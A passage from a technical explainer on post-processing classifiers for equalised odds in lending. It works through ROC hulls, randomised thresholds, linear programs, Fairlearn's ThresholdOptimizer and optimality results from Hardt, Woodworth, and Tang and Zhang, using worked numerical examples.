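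Base rates can therefore put groups at different points on the same curve, and the lender can undo this by moving a threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that error rates at a fixed threshold can vary greatly with a group's base rate and with the area under its curve. It argues that differences in error rates reflect the distribution of risk in each group more than the quality of the decisions. For equalised odds, it matters whether the base rates or the curves cause the difference, because no choice of thresholds can remove a gap between the curves.

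*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which one threshold per group nearly equalises the odds despite unequal base rates. The score predicts an adverse outcome, the positive class, which has a base rate of 50% in one group and 30% in the other. At a shared threshold of 0.50, the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the TPRs are 71.8% and 47.4%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its FPR to 26.9% and its TPR to 73.4%. The equalised-odds gap falls from 0.244 to 0.016, while overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%. The two groups' ROC curves must pass very close to each other at this point.

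The curves differ, as they do for the lender's groups A and B, when the score doesn't distinguish positives from negatives equally well in each group. They can cross because predictive accuracy can vary across the score range. A score may be better at picking out the safest borrowers in one group and the riskiest in another.

In practice, base rates and accuracy may well change together. Asiaee and Aryan consider their assumption most plausible when a group's underlying risk changes but the relation between features and outcomes does not. If a recession made borrowers with good records start to default, the scores of defaulters would rise, and the curve would move along with the base rate. Changing the thresholds cannot restore the lost accuracy. Hardt and colleagues advise decision-makers to invest first in better features and more data, and to use post-processing only when that is no longer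 possible.

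## 2016: how randomised thresholds equalise both error rates

A lender that draws thresholds at random can reach every point in the convex hull of a group's ROC curve. The hulls of two groups overlap much more than their curves do, so the lender has many shared points to choose from even when one curve lies entirely above the other. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the shared point with the lowest expected loss and how to reach it in each group. They gave one construction for models that output only yes-or-no decisions and another for models that output scores.

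### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender has thrown away its grades and kept only each applicant's group and the decision under its usual rule, "medium or above". A derived predictor can use nothing but these two facts and chance. In each group, therefore, the lender has two numbers to choose:

- q₁, the probability of accepting someone the old rule approved
- q₀, the probability of accepting someone the old rule rejected

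With two groups that makes four acceptance probabilities, and they describe the new rule completely. If the old rule had a false positive rate of F and a true positive rate of T in a group, the new rule has

FPR = F × q₁ + (1 − F) × q₀

TPR = T × q₁ + (1 − T) × q₀

Setting each probability to 0 or 1 gives four extreme rules.

| q₁ | q₀ | What the lender does | A: (FPR, TPR) | B: (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
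| 0 | 0 | Refuses everybody | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | Keeps the old decisions | (0.25, 0.90) | (0.40, 0.80) |
| 0 | 1 | Reverses the old decisions | (0.75, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.20) |
| 1 | 1 | Accepts everybody | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Hardt and colleagues proved that a derived predictor can reach every point in the region with these four corners, and no point outside it. The region is a parallelogram because the two rates are linear in q₁ and q₀. The diagonal of the ROC graph cuts it in half. When the old decisions are better than chance, the corner for reversed decisions is in the lower half, where decisions are worse than chance.

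The lender can choose the probabilities for A without affecting B's rates, and vice versa. Equalised odds requires only that both groups reach the same point, which must lie where the two parallelograms overlap. The lender wants the point in that overlap with the fewest errors.

### The linear program

Call the acceptance probabilities a₁ and a₀ in group A, and b₁ and b₀ in group B. Refusing everybody means 200 wrong decisions, one for each repayer. Accepting the people in A whom the old rule approved gains 90 repayers and lets in 25 defaulters, which removes 65 errors on balance. Accepting those it rejected gains 10 repayers and lets in 75 defaulters, which adds 65. The corresponding figure in B is 40 both times. The lender's problem is therefore to minimise

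200 − 65a₁ + 65a₀ − 40b₁ + 40b₀

subject to

0.90a₁ + 0.10a₀ = 0.80b₁ + 0.20b₀ (equal TPRs)

0.25a₁ + 0.75a₀ = 0.40b₁ + 0.60b₀ (equal FPRs)

with all four probabilities between 0 and 1. The objective and the constraints are all linear, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The conference version of the paper by Hardt and colleagues sets the problem up in this form, with four variables and two equations. The coefficients come from counts of people by group, outcome and original decision.

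The solution leaves group B alone (b₁ = 1, b₀ = 0), which puts the shared point at (0.40, 0.80). In group A it is

a₁ = 56/65 ≈ 0.86 and a₀ = 16/65 ≈ 0.25

The lender now refuses about one in seven of the group A applicants it used to approve, and accepts about one in four of those it used to reject. Group A's TPR is 0.90 × 56/65 + 0.10 × 16/65 = 0.80, and its FPR is 0.25 × 56/65 + 0.75 × 16/65 = 0.40. Wrong decisions rise from 95 to 120.

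A linear program that has a solution always has one at a corner of the set of allowed values. With four variables and two equations, at least two of the probabilities at such a corner are 0 or 1. In this example, both belong to group B. If the upper edges of the two parallelograms cross and the crossing is the shared point with the lowest expected loss, each group has one probability that is 0 or 1 and one between them that requires a random draw.

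The construction extends to any number of groups. Each additional group adds two equations, as it does with single thresholds, but it also adds two probabilities that can be chosen to satisfy them.

### From scores to a shared point

Working only from decisions discards any extra information in the scores. If the lender had kept only the decisions from a stricter rule, "high only", it could no longer tell medium from low, and the best shared point would be (0.20, 0.50), with 140 errors. With the grades, it can always do at least as well as with any one set of decisions derived from them.

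Hardt and colleagues therefore replace each parallelogram with the group's full ROC hull. Let U_g(f) be the height of the upper boundary of group g's hull at a false positive rate of f. Ignoring everything below the diagonal, the group can reach a point (f, t) if

f ≤ t ≤ U_g(f)

All groups can reach the point (f, t) only if t is no higher than the lowest of these boundaries at f. For a given FPR, a higher TPR is always better, so the lender should choose a point on that lowest boundary, which acts as the ROC curve of the equalised-odds system. Hardt and colleagues describe it as the pointwise minimum of the groups' curves, which is exact when the curves have no dents. If a curve has a dent, the hull edge that bridges the dent replaces that part of the curve.

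Where the curves cross, the lowest boundary switches from one group to another. In the earlier example of two crossing curves, with a default six times as costly as a refused repayer, a lender using single thresholds could do no better than lend to nobody, at a cost of 100 units per group. The first group has the lower curve to the left of the crossing, and its own best point, about (0.03, 0.33), lies there. The second group's curve passes above this point, so a randomised threshold can bring the second group down to it. The cost is then 83 units in each group. This is no higher than the first group's cost without any fairness requirement, but the second group's cost rises from 62 to 83.

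The lender chooses the point that minimises the expected cost per applicant, using Provost and Fawcett's formula with p as the share of all applicants who would repay. The lender needs only this overall share, not each group's base rate, because f and t are the same for every group. Hardt and colleagues' printed formula omits the factors p and 1 − p. This makes no difference when the two outcomes are equally common, but otherwise it can lead the lender to choose the wrong point. If four fifths of applicants in each group would repay, and the curves and equal costs stayed the same, the lender would accept everybody under the full formula, with errors in 20% of cases, but would still choose (0.40, 0.80) under the printed one, with errors in 24%.

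With continuous scores the hulls have curved edges, so the problem is no longer a linear program. But the lowest of several boundaries that all bend downwards also bends downwards, so any local minimum of the cost along it is also the global minimum. The search that finds the lowest-cost equal-opportunity rule therefore works here too. A lender with a finite number of grades can still use a linear program, with one acceptance probability for each grade in each group (six in the example).

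### Two thresholds and a coin

Each group now has to reach the chosen point. A group whose own curve passes through it uses a single threshold. Any other group uses a lower threshold and an upper one:

1. The lender accepts everyone whose score is above the upper threshold.
2. It refuses everyone whose score is below the lower threshold.
3. For a score in between, it tosses a weighted coin and accepts with probability w.

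This amounts to drawing the lower threshold with probability w and the upper one with probability 1 − w.

A suitable pair of thresholds exists for any point below a continuous ROC curve but above the diagonal. Consider the line through the point parallel to the diagonal. The curve is below this line at (0, 0), above it at the point's false positive rate, and below it again at (1, 1), so it crosses the line on both sides of the point. Mixing the thresholds at these two crossings reaches the point. Lines at other angles usually give other pairs that work equally well. In their credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people between the two thresholds, which leaves as few decisions as possible to chance.

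They say two thresholds are always enough because the graph has only two dimensions. That is right for continuous curves, but a score with only a few grades may need three. Suppose a default cost the lender twice as much as a refused repayer. The cheapest shared point would then be B's "high only" point, (0.20, 0.50), which does not lie on the line between any two of group A's four thresholds. The lender could reach it for group A by using "high only" 50% of the time, refusing everybody 35% and accepting everybody 15%. *Core concepts*, in the documentation of the Python package error_parity, allows for such cases by mixing at most two thresholds with, if necessary, a rule that ignores the score.

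### The lender's solution

At equal costs, two thresholds do suffice. The lowest boundary is group B's throughout, and its cheapest point is (0.40, 0.80), where B already is under "medium or above". For group A, this point is a third of the way along the line from "high only" at (0.10, 0.70) to "everybody" at (1, 1):

FPR = 2/3 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.40

TPR = 2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.80

The lender accepts every high-grade applicant in group A and one third of the rest, chosen at random. On average it lends to 80 of the group's repayers, down from 90, and to 40 of the group's defaulters, up from 25. All 25 additional errors are in group A. The table compares this rule with the others the lender might use.

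| Rule | A: (FPR, TPR) | B: (FPR, TPR) | Wrong decisions in 400 | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | (0.25, 0.90) | (0.40, 0.80) | 95 | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity at least cost | (0.175, 0.80) | (0.40, 0.80) | 97.5 | 0.225 |
| Equalised odds at least cost | (0.40, 0.80) | (0.40, 0.80) | 120 | 0 |

Equal opportunity adds 2.5 errors and equalised odds adds 25. Nearly all of those 25 come from the second requirement, equal FPRs, because the lender has to accept more of A's defaulters only because it accepts so many of B's. It does this by ignoring information in the grades. Medium-grade applicants in A repay 57% of the time and low-grade applicants 12% of the time, yet both now have the same one-in-three chance of a loan.

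The total is the same as under the rule derived from yes-or-no decisions because both rules put the groups at the same point. But the two rules treat individual applicants in A differently.

| Grade in A | Applicants | Usual rule | From the grades | From yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Medium | 35 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| Low | 85 | 0% | 33% | 25% |

The rule based on grades leaves 120 of A's 200 applicants to chance, and no rule that reaches this point can leave fewer. The other rule makes all 200 decisions depend on chance, but on average it overturns only about 37 of the lender's usual decisions, compared with 52 for the first rule. Equalised odds does not determine which rule is preferable.

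Because group B's curve sets the limit, better predictions for A alone would not help this lender. With a perfect score for A, it would make only 60 errors without a fairness requirement, all of them in B, but it would still make 120 under equalised odds. If it instead improved B's grades until they were as accurate as A's, it could use "medium or above" in both groups and make 70 errors, without randomising. Hardt and colleagues, like Cole before them, consider this pressure on the decision-maker a merit.

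The pressure does not weaken when the badly predicted group is small. If group B had only 10 repayers and 10 defaulters, spread over the grades in the same proportions, B's curve would be the same, so the lender would still have to move A to (0.40, 0.80). The lender's errors would rise from 41 to 66 among 220 applicants.

Randomising also cannot make lending worthwhile if the lowest boundary is too low. At a cost ratio of six to one, group B's boundary is never steep enough to justify a loan. The cheapest way to satisfy equalised odds is then to refuse everybody, including the high-grade applicants in group A whom the lender would otherwise accept.

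### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on the 2003 credit scores whose ROC curves they had drawn by race. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), for which TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, supplied the records of 301,536 people. Hardt and colleagues describe these as 301,536 scores, but about a fifth of the people had no score, usually because they had too few active accounts. According to the Federal Reserve, black people, younger people and residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to have a score, so any analysis of the scores leaves out a larger share of these groups.

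The score was TransUnion's TransRisk, which predicts whether a person will fall seriously behind on at least one existing account. Hardt and colleagues call it a FICO score, after the best-known American brand. The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate some of the labels for the four racial groups. The data on race came from applications for Social Security cards, and until 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other". For people who had applied only before then, the model estimated which of the later, more detailed categories they would have chosen.

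For each group, the study needed only the number of people, the distribution of their scores, and the share of people at each score who did not default on any account. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best interest rates, and at that score 82% of people did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For such a lender, a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have paid.

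They then computed the most profitable policy under each of five rules.

| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, with equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group and a coin, with equal TPRs and FPRs | 80.2% |
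| Demographic parity | One per group, with equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing but leaves the error rates unequal. Under both the race-blind rule and the maximum-profit rule, black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than others who would not default. Demographic parity reversed that disadvantage but reduced the lender's profit the most of the five rules.

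Equalised odds reduced profit by 19.8% and equal opportunity by 7.2%, so also requiring equal FPRs nearly tripled the loss, for the same reason as in the small example. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use the scores' greater accuracy for white people to turn away more white defaulters. Equalised odds forbids this, because white defaulters would then find it harder to get a loan than defaulters from other groups. The lender has to predict as badly for everyone as it does for the group with the least informative scores. It also lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

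The profit figures illustrate how the rules compare but do not estimate a real lender's losses. A bank cares about default on its own loan. At a score of 620, about 2% of new loans went bad, while 18% of people defaulted on some account. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly. They also treated the sample's rates as exact, so the study does not show how far the error rates would drift apart among new applicants.

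### The method in software

Developers can apply the construction through ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the Python library Fairlearn. They supply a model, a set of past cases with known outcomes and groups, and the name of a fairness criterion. The tool works out the thresholds from the past cases and applies them to new ones. Fairlearn is still under development, and the *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a Python package index, dates version 0.14.0 to June 2026.

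For equalised odds, it proceeds as follows:

1. It computes each group's ROC curve and drops the points that lie inside the hull.
2. It goes through a grid of false positive rates between 0 and 1, by default 1,000 of them, and at each one takes the lowest of the groups' boundaries.
3. It picks the grid point with the best overall accuracy, or the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate.
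4. For each group, it finds the two thresholds whose mixture gives the chosen FPR on that group's own boundary.
5. If this leaves a group's TPR too high, it makes some of that group's decisions without looking at the score.

Fairlearn offers only accuracy and balanced accuracy as objectives for equalised odds. A lender for whom a default costs 4.6 times as much as a refusal cannot enter that ratio, so the error rates it gets, shared by all groups, will generally not be the ones that minimise its costs.

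The last step differs from the two-threshold rule of 2016. The tool "pulls" a better-predicted group straight down towards the diagonal. With a probability that Fairlearn calls p_ignore, it disregards the score and gives a positive decision with a fixed probability c, which is the same in every group and equals the target FPR. With p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities of the two thresholds t₀ and t₁, the chance of a positive decision is

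p_ignore × c + (1 − p_ignore) × [p₀ × (1 if score > t₀) + p₁ × (1 if score > t₁)]

For the lender's group A, the boundary at an FPR of 0.40 has a TPR of 0.92. The tool reaches this point by using the "medium or above" threshold 80% of the time and accepting everybody the other 20%. To lower the TPR to 0.80, it ignores the grade with probability 3/13 and accepts those applicants 40% of the time. Applicants with high or medium grades then have an 86% chance of a loan, and those with low grades have a 25% chance. Although the tool has access to all three grades, it produces the same rule as the one derived from yes-or-no decisions, under which the decision for every applicant in A depends partly on chance.

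An example in the Fairlearn user guide shows how strong this effect can be on real data. It trains a model to predict which diabetes patients will return to hospital, then equalises the odds across the six racial categories in the records. The target false positive rate is 0.511.

| Category | Decisions that ignore the score | Thresholds (probability of each) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 44.5% | 0.084 (92%), 0.066 (8%) |
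| Hispanic | 31.1% | 0.084 (86%), 0.080 (14%) |
| African American | 10.7% | 0.093 (99%), 0.081 (1%) |
| Caucasian | 7.1% | 0.097 (71%), 0.088 (29%) |
| Unknown | Almost none | 0.094 (18%), 0.065 (82%) |
| Other | None | 0.113 (37%), 0.069 (63%) |

The model predicts best for Asian patients, so the tool most often makes predictions for them without using their scores. An Asian patient with a score above both thresholds has a 78% chance of a positive prediction, and one with a score below both still has a 23% chance. In the "Other" category these chances are 100% and 0%. "Other" and "Unknown" are hardly groups, but they are the two categories on or almost on their own ROC curves, and they set the error rates for everybody else.

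A developer can also choose which model output the tool uses. Before version 0.7, it used only the model's final predictions, which for a classifier are yes-or-no decisions. Since version 0.10, it has by default used predicted probabilities where the model provides them, so it works from the full curve. An optional setting allows reversed thresholds, which accept people with low scores. If the tool selects one, Fairlearn advises the developer to inspect the scores, because a higher score evidently does not indicate a more likely positive outcome.

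The tool makes new random draws each time it produces predictions, so the same person can get a different answer on a second run unless the developer fixes the random seed. The Fairlearn project warns that in some settings it is unacceptable for a person to have a chance of a positive decision regardless of their score. According to its release notes, Fairlearn *v0.13.0* added an option to tolerate a small gap between groups for every criterion except equalised odds, so developers using that criterion can't accept a little inequality in exchange for less randomness.

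## 2016 to 2022: when the gap can be closed, and when the result is the best possible

The 2016 method always returns some rule, because refusing everybody satisfies equalised odds. How useful the rule is depends on how much the score reveals within each group. Whether it is the best fair rule the lender could have had depends on whether the method starts from an excellent score, a poor one, or only yes-or-no decisions. Researchers had answered both questions by 2022, in papers that seem at first to contradict one another.

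### When a useful rule exists

A rule is useful if it accepts repayers at a higher rate than defaulters, which puts its point above the diagonal of the ROC graph. If the score gives at least one useful rule in every group, each group's ROC hull contains a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and that rule's point. The triangles share the diagonal as their base and all lie above it, so for any finite number of groups they overlap. Any point in the overlap above the diagonal gives a useful rule with equalised odds.

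If the score is worthless in even one group, that group's curve is the diagonal. Every rule derived from the score then accepts the group's repayers and defaulters at the same rate, and equalised odds requires that same rate in every other group. Suppose the lender's grades for group B didn't predict repayment at all, while group A's grades were unchanged. With no fairness requirement, the lender would make 135 wrong decisions among its 400 applicants, 35 in A and 100 in B. Under equalised odds it would make 200, as many as if it had no grades for either group.

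If a score beats chance in every group, the best rule with equalised odds will too, but perhaps only slightly. For example, a score might identify only the safest tenth of repayers in one group, which puts its best point at (0, 0.10), and only the riskiest tenth of defaulters in another, which puts it at (0.90, 1). The TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.10 at both points, but by only 0.05 at the best point the two groups share, about (0.47, 0.53). A useful rule may also be unprofitable, as every such rule was for the lender at a cost ratio of six to one.

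Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, stated an existence result with a looser condition. In Theorem 6, they assume that the features carry some information about the outcome and that the original yes-or-no decisions are "non-trivial", and conclude that post-processing those decisions can always produce a non-trivial rule with equalised odds.

An example published five years earlier, in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), shows that this condition is too loose. In it, half of all applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a second feature, such as a good or poor credit record, matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is any number between 0 and 1/4. Given the outcome, group and record are independent. With ε = 0.1, a thousand applicants from the two groups, P and Q, divide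 as follows.

| Group | Record | Repayers | Defaulters | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Good | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| P | Poor | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Q | Good | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| Q | Poor | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

The rule with the fewest errors accepts all of P and refuses all of Q. It is right 90% of the time, and the record carries information about repayment. But the rule is at (1, 1) within P and at (0, 0) within Q. Both points are on the diagonal, so a lender that starts from these decisions and must equalise the odds can do no better than chance.

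The first step of Tang and Zhang's proof contains a mistake. They infer from their assumptions that the TPR differs from the FPR within every group. This does not follow, because a classifier can fail to use a feature that would have helped it. The theorem is correct if it assumes this difference instead. The TPR may even be lower than the FPR, since the lender can reverse decisions that are worse than chance. Tang and Zhang also extend the guarantee from decisions to scores, where the same assumption is needed.

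### Fair rules without a coin

Tang and Zhang also asked when a rule that leaves nothing to chance can satisfy equalised odds. Their Theorem 4 concerns rules that may use every feature, not just a score. Its main condition is that, for each outcome y and every pair of groups a and b,

Σ P(x | a, y) over the profiles x accepted in a = Σ P(x | b, y) over the profiles x accepted in b

This is the definition of equalised odds written out feature by feature. A second condition requires each decision to occur in every group. Taken literally, that would exclude a lender that refuses everybody, even though such a lender satisfies equalised odds, so the theorem describes only rules that use both decisions.

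They regard the main condition as very restrictive, because nothing in choosing a rule for accuracy makes these sums balance. It is less restrictive when the features include fine detail. For example, instead of drawing one third of group A's medium- and low-grade applicants at random, the lender could choose the third whose account numbers are divisible by three. If account numbers have nothing to do with repayment, this deterministic rule has the same error rates over many applicants as the randomised one. However, an applicant may find it just as arbitrary as a random draw.

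### Why the best score is enough

A lender that post-processes a score ignores everything else it knows about an applicant except their group. Hardt and colleagues proved that this does not worsen the best achievable result if the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of the positive outcome given all the features and the group. Their Proposition 5.2 covers every "oblivious" requirement, which is one that depends only on the joint distribution of outcomes, groups and decisions. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity all qualify. For any such requirement and any loss function, some rule that meets the requirement using only the Bayes-optimal score, the group and chance does at least as well as every other rule that meets it.

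The proof turns an arbitrary rule into one that uses only the score:

1. Take any rule that meets the requirement, however it uses the features.
2. When an applicant arrives, note the applicant's score and group, and set the other features aside.
3. Draw a substitute set of features at random from people with the same score and group.
4. Apply the original rule to the substitute.

People with the same Bayes-optimal score have the same probability of repaying, whatever their other features. The swap therefore does not change the relation between outcome, group and decision, or the TPR, the FPR and the expected cost.

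Suppose the lender's grades capture everything it knows about repayment, and an existing rule accepts medium-grade applicants in group A only if they own a car. Group A has 35 medium-grade applicants, of whom 20 would repay and 14 own cars. Because the grade captures everything, car owners repay at the same rate as the others, so the rule accepts 8 repayers and 6 defaulters. Accepting each medium-grade applicant with probability 0.4 gives the same numbers on average. If car owners repaid more often than others with the same grade, random acceptance would be less accurate than the existing rule, but then the grade would not be Bayes-optimal.

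Neyman and Pearson's theory leads to the same conclusion through the ROC graph. Within a group, a higher Bayes-optimal score means a higher likelihood ratio, so the applicant's features are more typical of repayers relative to defaulters. Thresholds on that ratio give the highest possible TPR at each FPR, so no rule based on the same features can rise above the hull of the Bayes-optimal score's ROC curve. The lowest of the groups' hulls at each FPR is therefore the limit on what equalised odds allows, and only new features can raise it.

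### How much an imperfect score can cost

Nobody has the Bayes-optimal score. It is a property of the whole population, and Woodworth and colleagues point out that no method can learn it from a limited number of cases without further assumptions. Hardt and colleagues therefore bounded the loss from using an approximation. Let R be the Bayes-optimal score and S the score the lender has, both between 0 and 1. Their distance d is the largest value of

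|P(S > t | Y = y, G = g) − P(R > t | Y = y, G = g)|

over all thresholds t, both outcomes y and every group g. If the lender swapped R for S and kept its thresholds, no group's TPR or FPR would change by more than d. Theorem 5.6 then states that, when a mistake costs at most 1, the lender can derive an equalised-odds rule from S with

expected cost ≤ expected cost of the best equalised-odds rule + 2√2·d

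With d = 0.05 and errors as the measure of cost, the extra term is 0.14, or 57 more wrong decisions among 400 applicants.

A more direct argument gives a smaller bound. Suppose the best fair rule is at (F, T). Using S with the same thresholds, each group reaches a point with an FPR of at most F + d and a TPR of at least T − d. The upper boundary of a hull never falls as the FPR rises, so every group can reach (F + d, T − d). If that point is below the diagonal, every group can instead reach a point on the diagonal that is no worse. The FPR applies only to people with the negative outcome and the TPR only to the rest, so the expected loss rises by at most d. For the lender, that means at most 20 extra errors instead of 57.

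Both bounds are more useful as reassurance than as tools, because a lender that does not know R cannot calculate d. A large d also does not prove that anything is wrong, since deducting a constant from every score in one group can make d large without changing the best fair rule.

### What correcting decisions throws away

In the example with groups P and Q, the lender can be fair and make few errors by accepting everyone with a good record and refusing everyone else. In P it accepts 360 of 450 repayers and 10 of 50 defaulters. In Q it accepts 40 of 50 repayers and 90 of 450 defaulters. Both groups are at (0.20, 0.80), and the lender makes 200 wrong decisions among the thousand applicants. The odds are equal because group and record are independent once the outcome is known.

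Now suppose the lender trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible, keeps only its decisions and then applies the 2016 correction. The classifier accepts all of P and refuses all of Q, so the lender can only give everybody the same chance of a loan. Whatever that chance is, half the decisions will be wrong, compared with 20% under the fair rule based on the record. As ε shrinks, the error of the record rule falls towards zero, while that of the corrected classifier stays at 50%.

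This does not conflict with Proposition 5.2, because the lender has discarded the score. The last column of the table gives the Bayes-optimal score. With a threshold of 0.8 in P, the lender accepts applicants at 0.97 and refuses those at 0.69. With a threshold of 0.2 in Q, it accepts those at 0.31 and refuses those at 0.03. Post-processing therefore recovers the rule of accepting good records, without any randomness. The two groups have the same ROC hull, with its top corner at (0.20, 0.80), so no fair rule based on these features can have fewer errors. If the lender instead treats the classifier's decisions as a score of 1 or 0, the distance d between that score and the Bayes-optimal score is 1, the largest possible, and Theorem 5.6 gives no guarantee.

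| Rule | P: (FPR, TPR) | Q: (FPR, TPR) | Errors | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 10% | 1 |
| Those decisions, corrected | (q, q) | (q, q) | 50% | 0 |
| Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 on the score | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.80) | 20% | 0 |

A developer can lose the score without noticing, for instance by using a tool that reads only a model's final predictions, as Fairlearn's once did. A model may also output a number that is no more informative than a decision. Woodworth and colleagues show that this happens with the hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines. In their example, the best possible predictor under that loss outputs only the two extreme values, one for each group. They add that the guarantee of Proposition 5.2 extends to unrestricted models trained on any strictly convex loss, such as squared error.

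The problem in their second example is harder to avoid. It keeps the same population and trains with squared error, but allows the model only one feature. Group predicts repayment slightly better than the record does, so the model uses group and gives everyone in P a score of 0.9 and everyone in Q a score of 0.1. These scores match the repayment rates of the two groups, but they don't separate people who repay from people who don't within either group. To satisfy equalised odds, post-processing can only replace them with one constant for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.25. A model that used the record would have satisfied equalised odds with a squared error of 0.16. Capping the total size of the model's weights, a common precaution against overfitting, has a similar effect.

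Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a developer has to build fairness into the training. When the problem comes from post-processing hard decisions, it is easier to keep the model's probabilities and post-process those instead. Their conclusion holds for restricted models, and every model in practice is restricted in some way. But their example depends on a model that drops a valuable feature entirely because group membership can substitute for it, and experiments are needed to show how much real models lose in this way.

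### Fairness during training

Tang and Zhang's Theorem 7 gives a general explanation for the loss from correcting decisions. It compares two ways of finding a fair rule. One is to search all randomised rules based on features and group for the best one that satisfies equalised odds. The other is to find the most accurate classifier with no fairness requirement and then correct its decisions. The theorem shows that the second method is equivalent to the first with an extra restriction. Among people in the same group who received the same original decision, the new rule must accept those with the positive outcome and those with the negative outcome at the same rate.

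The restriction arises because the correction uses only the group and the old decision. Within a group, it cannot accept repayers at a higher rate than defaulters who got the same decision from the classifier. In the example, the classifier accepted everybody in P, so any correction must accept P's repayers and defaulters at the same rate, whereas the rule based on records accepts 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters. Adding a restriction to a search can never improve its best result, so imposing fairness during training does at least as well as correcting decisions afterwards.

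That comparison assumes a perfect search of every possible rule with unlimited data. Woodworth and colleagues proved that learning the best fair classifier from a given family is computationally hard in general. They proposed a weaker requirement based on correlations, which makes training tractable for some models. As a compromise, they also proposed imposing approximate fairness in training and then post-processing the result on fresh cases, with a guarantee that depends on the number of cases.

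In Section 6.1 of their paper, Tang and Zhang reconcile Theorem 7 with the 2016 result and describe the two as complementary. Theorem 7 is about correcting yes-or-no decisions. If the lender instead post-processes the Bayes-optimal score, the extra restriction disappears, because the score separates people whom the classifier had treated alike, and the outcome is as good as any training method could achieve.

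Later authors have not always distinguished these cases. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites Woodworth and colleagues as having shown that post-processing cannot achieve optimal accuracy under equalised odds. That is true of hard decisions and can be true of scores from restricted models, but by Proposition 5.2 it is false for the Bayes-optimal score.

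### Why the better-predicted group has no single best rule

Even with the best possible score, the optimal fair rule may not be unique. For the lender with three grades, the cheapest fair point is (0.40, 0.80), which is on the boundary of group B's hull and strictly inside group A's. Write F and T for the two rates in each group. The lender wants to minimise its wrong decisions,

200 + 100F_A − 100T_A + 100F_B − 100T_B

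subject to F_A = F_B and T_A = T_B. The standard method puts a price on breaking each equation, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds it to the cost. With a price λ for the FPRs and μ for the TPRs, the adjusted cost is

200 + (100 − λ)F_A − (100 − μ)T_A + (100 + λ)F_B − (100 + μ)T_B

Once the prices are right, the fair solution also minimises the adjusted cost in each group separately, with no further reference to the equations.

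In group A the adjusted cost is a linear function of F_A and T_A, and it has to be lowest at a point strictly inside the hull. A linear function that varies at all can always be lowered by a small step in some direction, and inside the hull there is room for a step in every direction. The function therefore cannot vary. Both its coefficients are zero, so λ = μ = 100, and the adjusted cost becomes

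200 + 200F_B − 200T_B

Each mistake in B now counts double and mistakes in A count for nothing. Minimising the adjusted cost over B's hull gives (0.40, 0.80), as before. Which grades the lender accepts in A does not affect the adjusted cost, so the only constraint there is to match B's rates. That gives two equations for three acceptance probabilities, one for each grade, so the solutions form a range between two extremes.

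| Grade in A | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 83% |
| Medium | 33% | 100% |
| Low | 33% | 22% |

Every mixture of these two rules is optimal, with 120 errors in total. The rule derived from yes-or-no decisions, which accepts 86%, 86% and 25%, is one of them. The second extreme gives medium-grade applicants a better chance of a loan than high-grade ones, yet it satisfies equalised odds and makes no more errors than the other mixtures. Jiang and Dobriban likewise observe that many classifiers can reach the same pair of rates, and they choose one that changes as few of the original decisions as possible.

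### When group thresholds are optimal

Much of the theoretical literature describes the best fair classifier as a threshold on the Bayes-optimal score, with a different value for each group. This is right for a single constraint, as the multipliers show. Equal opportunity constrains only the TPRs, so its multiplier can cancel the coefficient of T_A but leaves 100F_A unchanged. The adjusted cost therefore still varies, and its lowest point is on the edge of the hull, where thresholds can reach it. Demographic parity constrains the acceptance rate, which depends on both F and T. A multiplier that cancels one coefficient increases the size of the other, so the adjusted cost varies here too. Under either constraint, the lender needs to randomise only among applicants tied exactly at the threshold.

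Recent papers that keep to single constraints state the result correctly. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives the optimal rule as accepting a person when

η ≥ 1/2 + (λ/2)·w

where η is the Bayes-optimal score, λ is the multiplier and w is a weight that depends on the fairness criterion and the data. Sakata and Fukuchi give a form for demographic parity between two groups. If p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population, the thresholds on η are

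1/2 + t/(2p₁) and 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

A single number t moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions, and moves the smaller group's threshold further. The score is assumed to have a continuous distribution, so ties have no effect.

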